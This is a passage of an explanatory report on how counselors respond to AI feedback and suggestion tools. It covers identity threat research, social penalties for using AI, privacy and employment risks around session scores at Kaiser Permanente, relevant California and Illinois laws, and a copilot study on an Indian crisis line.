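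The students' peers had been in the room, so they could comment on tone, silence and posture. They had also played the client and could say how a reply felt. The AI worked from a transcript that sometimes mixed up the speakers, judged each reply in isolation and mostly advised more empathy and validation. But students liked its speed and the alternative wordings it suggested, which several planned to reuse. One student thought the AI's advice was more objective because a peer's reaction might apply only to that peer.

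In the second course, students practiced with simulated clients that spoke. Of the 25 survey respondents, 17 wanted the simulated client to tell them how they had made it feel, imitating the feedback peers already gave. Sixteen wanted comments on the session as a whole. One student worried that they had learned to please CARE instead of supporting a person. The trial's scoring carried much the same risk.

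The students' largest concern was that AI would replace peer support and feedback, a worry shared by 22 of the 25 in the survey at the end of the course. Students had found CARE's advice too narrow, so in the second half of the course the teaching assistant had already begun writing comments on three to five randomly chosen transcripts a week and posting them for everyone. Students welcomed this, and one said that it "combined the AI aspect with the human aspect".

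The trial's participants were mostly people with little access to training, while these students had classmates, instructors and regular supervision. A volunteer who otherwise gets no feedback has more to gain from mediocre AI comments than a doctoral student who would give up a conversation with another person to get them. CARE's comments also came from a small model released in 2023. Current models can process a whole session along with their earlier advice, so they should repeat and contradict themselves less, but they still won't have met the counselor in person.

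### Identity threat

Researchers describe the deeper discomfort as identity threat, which people experience when something seems likely to damage the value or meaning of who they are, or their ability to act accordingly. *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl, 2022) distinguishes between threats to physicians' professional recognition, which concern expertise and status, and threats to their professional capabilities, which concern autonomy, influence over decisions and the role of caring for patients.

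Between 2017 and 2019, the researchers showed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians a description of "Sherlock", an AI that recommends treatments. Threats to professional recognition and to professional capabilities both predicted whether people thought the system would make them feel less competent or less unique. When the analysis included both threats, only the threat to capabilities directly predicted resistance (a coefficient of 0.40, against a negligible 0.06 for recognition). Some of that link may exist because the two scales overlap. The threat scale covers whether physicians will lose control over medical decisions, and the resistance scale covers whether respondents want Sherlock to change how they make those decisions.

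A private feedback report casts doubt on a counselor's expertise, but she still makes her own decisions. If counselors react as the physicians did, such a report would hurt her pride more than it would make her refuse the tool, and she would resist more once the scores were used to dictate how she works.

The students felt more threatened than the physicians on both measures, but novices in the CORE-MI interviews were more likely to accept their scores. Both findings can be true. Beginners may feel threatened by a machine's assessment because they have too little experience to dismiss it.

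Persuading professionals that AI works may not make them feel less threatened by it. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students*, surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany. Respondents expected faster diagnoses and better follow-up care, but those with higher expectations did not feel significantly less threatened. Students again felt more threatened than clinicians, by about 0.7 standard deviations. The threat scale is imprecise, because the item respondents agreed with most was that AI will require doctors to keep updating their skills, and someone can agree with that without feeling threatened.

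Explaining an AI system's output, a common remedy for distrust, can increase the threat that professionals feel to their identity. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 292 medical students and health professionals read about software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Explaining the software's output raised trust (0.51) but also directly raised identity threat (0.35). Trust in turn lowered the threat slightly (−0.14), so the indirect effect through trust was about −0.07 (0.51 × −0.14), which offset only about a fifth of the direct increase. Requiring a signature for decisions made with the software also raised the threat (0.34).

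Counselors need to see the evidence behind a score to contest it, but a low empathy score is also harder to dismiss when the report links it to the exact moment a counselor changed the subject. This suggests that developers shouldn't expect an explanation to comfort counselors, though it doesn't justify hiding the evidence.

The review *Exploring the role of professional identity in the implementation of clinical decision support systems* (Ackerhans, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reports that hospital software can also strengthen professional identity. A report confirming that a trainee's reflections have improved could do the same. The main gap in this research is that participants judged imaginary diagnostic systems and received no assessment of their own conversations with patients.

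### What colleagues think

A counselor may like the tool and still keep quiet about it. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at the Johns Hopkins hospitals in Baltimore each read one of three descriptions of a physician treating diabetes. The physician either used no AI, used generative AI as the primary aid, or used it only to verify a decision.

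| Rating of the physician | No AI | AI to verify | AI as primary aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1–7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience (1–5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Clinicians still rated people who used AI to check their own decisions almost a full point lower on skill. They seemed to look down on the user but approve of the tool, rating generative AI as somewhat useful for accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7) and a version customized for their institution as more useful (4.96).

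The experiment did not include a physician who consulted a human colleague, so asking for any help, not just AI help, might have lowered the ratings. Research on office work makes that explanation less likely. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four experiments with 4,439 people. People who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others do judge them that way. The team's 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, shows that AI users are also judged more harshly than people who get help from other sources. In a hiring task, the people reluctant to choose AI users were those who didn't use AI themselves.

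The size of the penalty varies a good deal. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, found that reviewers of identical computer code rated an engineer 9% less competent if they believed AI had helped, and the drop was larger for women and older workers. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, members of the public also rated physicians lower for using AI, but by less than 0.3 points on competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Counseling is highly social work, and Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) found in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* that people judge the use of AI more harshly for social tasks than for practical ones, partly because it suggests that the user doesn't care.

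In all of these cases, though, AI contributed to the work itself. A counselor who reads AI comments on last week's session conducted that session without AI. Colleagues may regard the feedback as training, like a course or a textbook, or they may assume she needed remedial help. No published experiment seems to have tested which reaction is more common. If a clinic gives the reports only to counselors who are struggling, colleagues will see using the tool as a sign of weakness.

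### The supervisory relationship

Many counselors object that supervision depends on a relationship, which software can't have. Brinck, Soldner and colleagues (2026) write in *An AI Perspective on Counseling Supervision* that writers on supervision have emphasized the bond between supervisor and counselor, together with agreed goals and tasks, for over half a century. The 20 therapists whom Nazir (2026) interviewed for *Therapists and Technology* would accept AI only if it complemented human therapists and left the relationship at the core of the work intact.

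The objection is partly practical. A trainee who was attracted to a client, or frightened of one, has to admit it before anyone can help, and she is more likely to tell a person she trusts. A supervisor who knows her can also tell whether a flat session reflects poor technique or a death in the family. And when that supervisor criticizes her harshly, she has months of evidence that the supervisor wants her to succeed. CARE's comments came with no such history, which may be why six of them hurt so much.

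But even in a good relationship, supervisors work largely from the counselor's own account, and the self-ratings above give little reason to rely on it. Supervisors don't have time to hear every session. With ten counselors who each see 20 clients a week for 50 minutes, that would take about 167 hours a week. Brinck and colleagues note that in some settings supervision takes place only "as needed".

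Software can review all 200 sessions by the next morning. It can detect that a counselor interrupts more in the afternoon, or that she stops asking open questions when a client cries. Nobody would spot such patterns in one recording chosen by the counselor, who is unlikely to choose her worst. The software can also give feedback while she still remembers what she was trying to do.

Brinck and colleagues illustrate how AI feedback and human supervision could work together. Jalen, a trainee, is confident about a session until he sees from AI notes and the transcript that he talked over a client who found it hard to assert herself. His supervisor, Lexi, goes through the passage with him and discusses his good intentions. The example describes a hoped-for outcome rather than a tested one, but it is sensible to have software find such moments and a supervisor help the trainee cope with them.

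It is still uncertain how well AI feedback compares with a supervisor's. Brinck and colleagues cite one study in which participants found professors' comments clearer, more practical, more relevant and deeper than AI's. In another study they cite, trainees in Gestalt therapy rated ChatGPT's feedback as good as or better than human supervisors' in several respects, including empathy. The relational objection is a strong argument against replacing supervisors but a weak one against giving them better information.

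AI review of every session could discourage counselors more than any supervisor could, because it would produce so many corrections. At the rate of six corrections in seven replies, a session with 100 counselor utterances would produce about 86 corrections, and a week of 20 sessions would produce more than 1,700.

### Objections that redesign can answer, and those it can't

Developers can change most of what the CARE participants disliked:

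| Complaint | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Corrections on nearly every reply | Flag no more than an experienced supervisor would |
| The same advice repeated | Group similar problems and show one example of each |
| Comments that contradict each other | Have the model read the whole session and its own earlier comments |
| Nothing but empathy | Score the skill the counselor is working on that week |
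| Suggested replies that sound like someone else | Offer several short options, or describe the aim and leave the wording to her |

Louie and colleagues propose the first two changes themselves. They also suggest that software could estimate a learner's emotional state and soften its comments when her confidence is low. That seems unwise, since a counselor who dislikes having a machine assess her empathy is unlikely to want it to assess her mood too.

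A gentler tool isn't necessarily a better one. In the comparison with professors that Brinck and colleagues describe, AI consistently gave higher scores than the human raters, so software can be too generous as well as too critical. A counselor who already places herself at the 80th percentile has little need for inflated praise. Researchers could randomly vary how many corrections counselors receive and measure which number leads to better sessions, since satisfaction ratings alone would favor tools that flatter.

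The students fear that the software will replace their peers, and better comments from it would only make replacement more tempting. It is up to the school or clinic to address this fear. It could do so directly by committing in writing to keep supervision hours unchanged, and counselors could hold their employer to that commitment.

Some counselors would refuse AI feedback even if the reports were accurate, tactful and brief. They believe that only someone who can be moved by a client should judge whether another person has been moved, or that being assessed by a machine is demeaning in itself. No trial can refute either belief. A manager can find out whether a counselor objects on these grounds by asking whether they would accept a perfect report. If not, spending more on improving the software won't change their mind.

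The objection that only a human should criticize a counselor's work deserves more weight when the judgment is official. A counselor can reasonably insist that a person who has listened to her sessions decide whether she passes her training or keeps her job. The objection is weaker against private feedback that she can ignore, and weaker still when nobody would otherwise listen to her sessions. Her clients also have an interest, because a client she keeps interrupting doesn't benefit from a rule that only a human may point it out.

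## Fear that recordings and scores will be misused

A counselor may welcome a private report on last week's session and still refuse to record the next one, because her clinic could later use such reports to set her pay or decide whether to keep her. Several counselors who tried CORE-MI had this worry. In the survey by Kleine and colleagues, however, privacy concerns did not separately predict intention to use a feedback tool.

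### How a practice score becomes a personnel record

Suppose a clinic buys a feedback tool for training and promises that only the counselor will see her reports. Two years later, it has thousands of scores on file. A manager has to choose which of two counselors to let go, and the scores are the only numbers she has to compare them. The clinic could let her use the scores by changing who can open the file, without any new software.

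The table follows a score through such a change, with the protections that a counselor and client in the United States would typically have.

| Step | Who has the data | What protects the client | What protects the counselor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the session | The clinic and usually the software company | Consent and medical privacy law | The option to decline, if the clinic offers one |
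| Storing the score | The clinic, the company or both | Medical privacy law, if the file identifies the client | Clinic policy and the contract with the company |
| Showing it to a manager | The manager | The same law, though it allows staff reviews | Clinic policy or a union contract |
| Using it for pay, discipline or caseload | The personnel department | Little that is specific to this use | Employment law, which varies by state, or a union contract |
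| Giving it to an insurer | The insurer | Limits on what insurers may receive about a client | Whatever the clinic and the insurer have agreed |

Counselors have less protection than clients because medical privacy law exists to protect patients. The main federal law, HIPAA, treats evaluating practitioners as part of a provider's ordinary operations, so a clinic generally doesn't need a client's separate permission to use her records for that purpose. A client who agreed to a recording "to improve care" might be surprised to learn that her clinic used it in deciding to dismiss her therapist.

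Privacy law protects counselors even less when the data doesn't identify clients. An insurer could ask a clinic for each counselor's average fidelity score and pay less for sessions with counselors who score below some threshold. A list of these scores could end a counselor's career even though it contains no information about clients.

Even a seemingly sensible use of scores could penalize the best counselors. If a manager sent the most difficult clients to the counselors with the best scores, those counselors would get harder work and then lower scores, because a withdrawn or hostile client gives a counselor less to reflect back.

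Telephone work in health care already has some of these steps. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health insurer and provider Kaiser Permanente, describes struggling with technology designed to score her empathy, because she has a hoarse voice (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026). Nurses at Kaiser's call centers complain that monitoring software and AI put speed and savings ahead of safety, according to The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026). The nurses receive monthly scores for speed and activity, and managers question them about calls longer than 15 minutes, according to *Kaiser Permanente implementing invasive AI surveillance of advice hotline nurses* (2026) on the World Socialist Web Site, a political outlet hostile to the company.

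These are employees' accounts of call-center work, and none describes a counselor who lost pay or a job over an automated session score. They do show that a large health provider has measured its staff's conversations and, if the nurses are right, confronted staff with the results. Pillion's case also shows how an error can keep affecting the same person. A hoarse voice affects every call, so the errors in her scores would not average out over a year as random ones would.

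### How consequences distort the score

In the 1970s the social psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more they are tempted to manipulate it and the more it distorts the work it was meant to measure. Session scores are easy to manipulate because most of them are simple ratios.

The counselor in the earlier example asked 12 questions, 8 of them open, and made 9 reflections, 3 of them complex. A common standard for basic competence in motivational interviewing is one reflection per question, and the table shows three ways she could reach it.

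| Change | Reflections to questions | Open questions | Complex reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 67% | 33% |
| Leave out the four closed questions | 1.125 | 100% | 33% |
| Repeat the client's words three more times | 1.00 | 67% | 25% |
| Replace three open questions with complex reflections | 1.33 | 56% | 50% |

The counselor could exceed the standard by leaving out four questions, without listening any better. All her remaining questions would then be open ones. But one of the four might have been "Are you thinking of killing yourself?", which is sometimes the most important question in the session. She could also meet the standard by echoing the client three more times, which would probably annoy the client.

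Only the last change requires her to understand the client better, and it is the only one that lowers her share of open questions. A clinic that paid bonuses for a higher share would discourage the improvement it wanted.

Small errors also matter more when scores have consequences. A counselor with nine reflections and nine questions has a ratio of 1. If the software mistakes one reflection for a question, she has eight and ten, and her ratio drops to 0.80. In a private report, this is a nuisance, and she can spot the mistake on the timeline. If her clinic requires a ratio of 1, she fails because of one mislabeled sentence.

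The counselor can also choose which sessions the software analyzes. To learn, she should submit the session that went badly. But if the score counts toward her pay, she will submit the one that went well, and she may ask for consent to record only from clients who talk easily. The clinic then gets higher scores but learns less about its counselors. Requiring her to record every session would prevent this, but it would take away her control over the recordings and put more pressure on clients to agree to being recorded.

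The figures above are calculated rather than observed, so it is uncertain how often counselors would do any of this. Many would ask about suicide even if it lowered their scores. But a clinic that ties money to a ratio is relying on counselors' conscience to outweigh the incentive it created.

### What clients agree to when a session is recorded

Feedback on real sessions usually begins with a recording, and Kaiser already routinely records appointments to draft clinical notes. The software, Abridge, which Kaiser announced in 2024, doesn't score clinicians. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that Abridge records entire appointments, including therapy sessions, and that several clinicians say they can't tell patients where the recordings go because Kaiser hasn't told them.

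Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland and a member of the union's bargaining committee, chose not to use Abridge. She says that when her committee asked about privacy, managers said they had vetted the technology but declined to show any evidence. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker in Southern California, recalls that a supervisor called it unprofessional for a coworker to share personal beliefs about AI at work.

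Kaiser told the reporters that it records people only with their knowledge and consent, keeps recordings for no longer than 14 days, complies with HIPAA and doesn't use the data to train AI models. These claims may be true, but a therapist who asks a client for consent is vouching for the arrangement, and she can't honestly do that if she can offer only a general assurance.

A recording of a therapy session also contains more than the therapist's notes. A note might read "discussed conflict at home," while the recording has the client's exact words about her husband, who never agreed to have them recorded. Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, says in The Markup that such material can hurt people in custody cases, immigration proceedings and security clearances. In Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*,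 Leanna Fortunato of the American Psychological Association says therapists worry about how much clients reveal in nearly an hour. She doesn't think they oppose technology in general, and one Kaiser social worker in the same article sees some advantages in Abridge, an AI scribe.

A client can formally consent without feeling free to refuse. According to Marcucci-Morris, clinicians learn to tell patients that the software reduces clinicians' burnout and gives them more time with their families. A client who likes her therapist will feel guilty about refusing. Pacheco's own doctor announced that the app would be running and didn't ask for her consent. She objected and the doctor stopped the recording, but she sensed the doctor's discomfort and later changed doctors.

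A feedback tool might make it easier or harder to ask a client for permission to record. A therapist can honestly say, "I'd like to record this so that I can learn from it," which makes clear that the therapist is the one who needs to improve. But the client also learns that someone is grading the session, and a generous client may try to help by being cooperative. Marcucci-Morris believes that any recording changes how patients behave. If she is right, the software scores a slightly different session from the one that would have happened without the recording.

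### Session data as training material

Counselors also fear that they are helping to train software that will replace them. The fear has a technical basis, because a transcript in which software or an expert has marked the good replies is excellent material for training a chatbot to give good replies. A counselor's corrections are also useful for training. If she tells the tool that a sentence was a complex reflection and not a question, she improves both her score and the company's data.

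When a consent form says session data may be used for "training", it may cover two different uses. A company can use the data to build or improve software that scores counselors, which is how CORE-MI was made and which benefits the people who supplied the sessions. It can also use the data to build a product that talks to clients directly. A counselor or client could reasonably agree to one use and refuse the other.

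Data from counseling has already ended up in other products. Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, shared anonymized conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had founded to sell customer-service software. The charity ended the arrangement in early 2022, days after Politico reported it. Loris.ai used the data to help businesses talk to customers, so the case doesn't show a charity replacing its volunteers. But neither the volunteers nor the people in crisis had written their messages to improve customer service, and many of them found that use unacceptable even with names removed.

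Therapy data is also harder to anonymize than most medical data. A clinic can delete the client's name from a transcript, but a story about a brother who is mayor of a small town still identifies her.

Kaiser denies training AI on the data it collects, and Proof News reports an assurance that Abridge doesn't train its models on Kaiser patients' data. Clinicians and patients can't easily check these claims. Alvarez says that contracts between health systems and AI companies vary widely on training, retention and what happens to the data when the contract ends, and that patients seldom see the terms. A change of ownership or a new contract could also undo these assurances, and it is hard to remove a session from a model already trained on it.

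### The dispute at Kaiser Permanente

The best-known conflict between therapists and an employer over AI concerns triage and staffing rather than feedback on sessions, so it shows what clinicians fear from an employer but not what feedback tools have done. Even so, a therapist who thinks her employer wants to replace her will be suspicious when it asks to record her work.

The National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) represents 2,400 psychologists, social workers and family therapists at Kaiser in Northern California. Their contract expired in September 2025. They struck for a day in March 2026 over AI, joined by more than 23,000 nurses, as Newsday reported. The union's fact sheet, which is campaign material, objects to three of Kaiser's proposals:

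| Topic | Wording the union wants to have or keep | Kaiser's position, according to the union |
|---|---|---|
| AI | New technology "is not to replace but to assist" employees, as in the Southern California contract | Refuses this wording in the north because it needs "flexibility" |
| Layoffs | Using outside therapists "will NOT result in the elimination" of employed ones | Using outside therapists may have that result |
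| Models of care | No clause giving Kaiser full control | Kaiser has "sole discretion" to change them |

Kaiser calls the fears about replacement false. In March, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff that AI doesn't replace human assessment or make care decisions, that the layoff language had been in its contracts for decades, and that its mental health workforce had doubled in ten years. But past growth doesn't show what the company will do when AI can do more of the work, and a company with no plans to replace anyone gives up little by saying so in a contract. Still, Kaiser may just not want to bind itself for four years in a field that changes so quickly.

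Kaiser instead offered a joint AI committee of managers, clinicians and union representatives. In a June message, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said that the union rejected the offer outright after 34 bargaining sessions, and that both sides agreed to mediation. The union calls the committee powerless because Kaiser could veto the union's appointments and ignore the committee's recommendations.

On July 20, the union filed a complaint with California's Department of Managed Health Care about how Kaiser decides which mental health patients to see first. The complaint concerns the "e-visit", an online questionnaire for people who think they may have anxiety or depression. According to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), software uses their multiple-choice answers to recommend an option such as virtual therapy, a health class or a self-care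 app. The union says the software does this immediately and without a licensed clinician, and that state law forbids software from replacing a clinician's judgment in this way.

Kaiser replied that the e-visit doesn't use AI to diagnose or make clinical decisions, and that patients can phone a live person at any point. In an earlier blog post, it had said that a health professional reviews the answers and that patients get a response within four hours. The union doubts that anyone could review answers as quickly as the recommendations appear. The regulator, which confirmed in July that it was investigating, should be able to resolve this from Kaiser's records of when each patient finished and who opened the file.

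Whether patients have suffered is harder to establish. Marcucci-Morris says that the people who reach her after about two weeks are now more seriously ill. Harimandir Khalsa, who does triage at Kaiser's Walnut Creek center, told Romeo that her team had shrunk from nine to three in just over three years and that up to a third of her callers had struggled to get appropriate care (*Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients*, 2026). These clinicians see the patients, so their accounts are some evidence of harm. But Kaiser had long waits well before the e-visit, and the state fined it for them in 2014. Having fewer staff would also cause delays even without an algorithm.

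The San Francisco Board of Supervisors, whose city buys insurance from Kaiser, held a hearing on July 21 that Kaiser didn't attend. KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* reports that one supervisor said Kaiser's absence suggested the workers' picture was accurate. But a company in the middle of bargaining has other reasons to stay away. KQED also reports that Kaiser's settlements since 2023 over access to behavioral care total more than $231 million, which helps explain why so few people believe its assurances.

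Mediation was set for August 11 to 14, and on August 10 Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) repeated the committee offer. *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI* (Gokhale, 2026) reports that the supervisors had adopted their resolution by September 3. The resolution urges Kaiser to limit AI in mental health care but can't compel it to.

### Laws on recording, AI and discipline

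Illinois passed one of the first American laws on AI in therapy in August 2025. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks. If this involves recording or transcribing a session, they must first tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what purpose, and get the client's consent. The law does not allow AI to make therapeutic decisions on its own, conduct therapy with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

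The law's ban on detecting emotions could apply to feedback tools that rate how a client responded to the counselor, but the wording is unclear and lawmakers had chatbots in mind. The law also exempts peer support, so it doesn't cover some volunteers. It protects clients much better than counselors, because a clinic could obtain every consent the law requires and then rank its therapists by score.

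California considered both problems in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom decided on four relevant bills by the end of September:

| Bill | What it does or would have done | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers | Signed |
| AB 1979 | Requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care | Signed |
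| AB 2575 | Would have protected clinicians who override such software | Vetoed |
| SB 903 | Would have required informed consent before AI records, transcribes or triages therapy clients | Vetoed |

SB 947 comes closest to addressing the counselor's fear. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 as too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Business groups made the same objection to the new version, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The weak point in its ban on automated discipline and dismissal is the word "solely", because a manager who reads a low score, glances at the file and signs the dismissal may have complied. The ban may also leave a clinic free to use scores to set pay or caseload.

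AB 1979 deals with software that informs a client's care, so it helps a therapist who disagrees with a risk score more than one who disputes her empathy rating. It gives a therapist in California a stronger claim to her own judgment, but she has no new protection if her employer punishes her for using it, because Newsom vetoed AB 2575. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) recounts his objection that the bill's rules against retaliation would have made the state's Labor Commissioner judge clinical standards.

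Associations of psychologists, therapists and counselors supported SB 903 (KQED, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*), which passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Newsom vetoed it because he found its restrictions too broad, including the requirement that a professional approve routine screening results. Even without the bill, California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. The bill would have added a duty to explain that AI would process the recording and why.

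According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), the bill would have barred companies from sharing, selling, storing or training models on therapy data in a manner "inconsistent with any applicable law". This mostly repeats existing prohibitions, so it would have done little for a counselor worried about training a chatbot.

### Four safeguards and how they fail

With so little protection in law, much depends on the clinic's own rules.

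**Voluntary use** lets a counselor refuse before any data exists, but pressure from managers can easily weaken that choice. Marcucci-Morris could decline Abridge, but she also represents colleagues under investigation for late paperwork, and says that managers often recommend the software to them as a way to avoid further discipline. She considers that coercive. A manager might call it practical help, and both could be right, but someone whose job is at risk isn't choosing freely. Use is voluntary only if a counselor can say no without giving a reason and keep the same workload and prospects. One drawback is that the counselors who most need feedback may be the ones who refuse it.

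When only counselors can see their scores, they have little reason to manipulate them. But if they are allowed to show the scores to managers, colleagues can still put pressure on one another by doing so. Counselors with excellent scores will bring them to their annual reviews, then those with good scores will, and soon managers will assume that anyone who shows nothing is hiding poor scores. To prevent this, managers also need to refuse to look at scores that counselors offer them. The clinic should also ask the software company whether clinic administrators can open individual reports, because blocking access is safer than relying on a promise not to look.

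Deleting recordings and scores limits what can leak and what a future manager can find. Kaiser's 14-day limit on keeping recordings is short. But if a clinic deletes a recording and keeps the score, the counselor is worse off than if it had kept both, because she can no longer play the passage that would prove the software wrong. Clinics should therefore never keep a score longer than the recording it is based on. Deleting the clinic's copies also doesn't remove the software company's copies unless the contract requires it.

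**Union or contract terms** give counselors something they can enforce. The phrase Kaiser accepted in Southern California wouldn't help much here, because a score that a manager uses in a disciplinary meeting could still count as technology that assists. A useful clause would name the permitted purpose, list who may see a score, and bar its use for pay, discipline or caseload. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* presents Kaiser's agreement with another group of its unions as a landmark in giving workers a say in decisions about AI. Having a say is valuable before a clinic buys software, but it doesn't stop a manager from viewing a recording or score afterward.

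Contract terms also last only until the next negotiation. Kaiser's therapists won protections with a ten-week strike in 2022 and were defending them in 2026. Many counselors, including private practitioners and crisis-line volunteers, have no union at all.

Clinics also need to protect clients. A consent form could have separate boxes for recording, feedback to the counselor and AI training, so that a client can accept the first two and refuse the third. The form should also say that refusing won't affect the client's care, and the counselor should keep that promise.

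### The case for letting managers see scores

Keeping recordings and scores private protects bad counselors along with good ones. A client whose counselor talks over her every week can't compare that counselor with others, and may conclude that therapy doesn't work for her. Counselors are also poor at noticing which clients are getting worse. If software has detected the interruptions in 40 sessions and only the counselor knows, the clinic is failing its clients by keeping its promise of privacy to staff.

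This is a strong reason to let someone act on the scores, but a weak reason to act on the scores alone. Suppose that 10 of a large clinic's 200 counselors give poor care, and the software flags 8 of them along with a tenth of the other 190. Of the 27 flagged counselors, 19 are doing acceptable work, so a manager who disciplined everyone flagged would be wrong about 70% of the time. A senior clinician could listen to two sessions from each of the 27 in about 45 hours, and would probably find most of the 8 who give poor care. Listening to two sessions from each of the 200 would take more than 330 hours.

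A clinic could keep ordinary scores private and let a named clinician see only a persistent pattern that might harm clients, such as never asking about suicide when a client hints at it. The clinician would listen to the sessions before anyone drew a conclusion, and the counselor would hear the same recordings and could respond. Any discipline would rest on what the clinician heard, and the score would stay out of the counselor's personnel file. Managers could use team averages to decide what training to buy, although in a team of three, people will guess whose scores are behind the average.

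The clinic has to tell counselors all this before the first recording. If they know that a pattern of missed suicide risk will be reported to a senior colleague, they can decide whether to take part on those terms. If the clinic promises complete privacy and adds the exception after a scandal, counselors will have good reason to doubt its other promises, including those it made to clients.

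## Live suggestions during counseling: acceptance, over-reliance and skill loss

Counselors have little time to question live suggestions. Some of the best evidence on how they handle this time pressure comes from a crisis line in India, where nearly all survey respondents liked the suggestion tool.

### A copilot on an Indian crisis line

The Vandrevala Foundation's helpline offers free counseling over WhatsApp at all hours. In March 2025 it introduced a copilot that drafts replies for counselors, and the tool eventually reached more than 200 of them. A counselor can request a draft at any point in a chat. The draft, which is meant to follow the helpline's training guidelines, appears in a separate panel, where the counselor can send, edit or discard it.

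Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, drew on four sources. They interviewed 20 counselors, watched 8 others at work for about half an hour each, collected 56 survey responses and analyzed 27,778 drafts that counselors had substantially edited before sending. The survey results look like a triumph:

| Survey statement | Share who agreed |
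|---|---|
| The copilot is helpful or extremely helpful | 98.2% |
| I am likely to continue using it | 89.3% |
| It helps me frame my sentences better | 83.9% |
| It improves my efficiency | 80.4% |
| It reduces my stress | 78.6% |
| It has enhanced my counseling skills | 69.6% |
| It helps me ensure clients' physical safety | 67.9% |
| Using it fits my approach to counseling | 53.6% |

The top figure represents 55 of 56 people, and the other person chose "somewhat helpful". In interviews, one counselor said the drafts reminded them to show empathy when they were rushing. Another hadn't noticed that a client's husband was missing from her story until a draft mentioned it. The bottom row shows that only 30 of the 56 thought the tool fitted the way they counsel, so many people found it useful without thinking it suited their approach.

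In response to an open-ended survey question about drawbacks, 23.2% of respondents mentioned repetitive drafts, 21.4% a robotic tone, 17.9% missing context and 10.7% worries about authenticity. In the interviews, 90% of participants raised authenticity, including one counselor who said, "They're still not my sentences."

Part of that gap comes from the method, since people write less in a survey box than they say in an hour-long interview, and the interviews deliberately included counselors who avoided the copilot. The team also counted a theme if any one of three coders saw it in the transcript, so the same interviewee could be counted in conflicting groups. 65% of interviewees usually edited the drafts, 50% sometimes did and 35% rarely did, which adds up to 150%. The interview percentages show what counselors talk about, but they are too imprecise to show how many hold a given view.

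### Who answered the survey

The line sent the survey in April and May 2025 to the 69 counselors who had used the copilot for at least a month. The 81% response rate is good, but a counselor who tried two drafts, disliked them and stopped would not have received it.

The 55 satisfied respondents make up at most about 27% of the more than 200 counselors who were eventually offered the tool. The real approval rate could be higher, since some of the others may have joined later and many may have liked the copilot but were never asked. The opinion of most counselors is therefore unknown. The line's managers also helped recruit participants for the survey, the interviews and the observations. Use of the tool was voluntary, but managers encouraged it, and a volunteer may hesitate to tell them it is bad.

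Records of use are more informative than stated approval, because people can sincerely praise a tool they hardly use. Of the 28 counselors the team interviewed or observed, two had requested more than 10,000 drafts by March 2026 and seven had requested fewer than 100. One of those seven was the counselor who valued the reminders about empathy and called the copilot "a nice protective shield".

Pham and colleagues organize their results around an extended version of the Technology Acceptance Model and conclude that the model leaves out authenticity, ethical values and the wish to develop one's own skills. One new volunteer refused to use the copilot because they believed that a counselor who uses AI doesn't really learn.

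### What counselors did with the drafts

The edit analysis began with 94,209 messages from 108 counselors over seven months. The team removed 70.5% of them before looking at the edits, and a reader could easily take that figure for the share of drafts that counselors sent unchanged. It isn't. The excluded messages include drafts that counselors rejected as well as drafts they sent almost word for word. (The cutoff was 0.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording on which identical texts score 1.) Subtracting the 27,778 edited messages from the total leaves 66,431, which is exactly 70.5%, so the figure covers both groups together. The paper doesn't report the split, and very different splits fit the same total:

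| If counselors rejected | They sent almost unchanged | Share of all 94,209 |
|---|---|---|
| No drafts | 66,431 | 70.5% |
| 30,000 drafts | 36,431 | 38.7% |
| 60,000 drafts | 6,431 | 6.8% |

Counselors accepted most drafts in the first case and rejected most in the last. Pham and colleagues write that counselors frequently accepted suggestions, which may well be true, but the acceptance rate can't be calculated from the published numbers.

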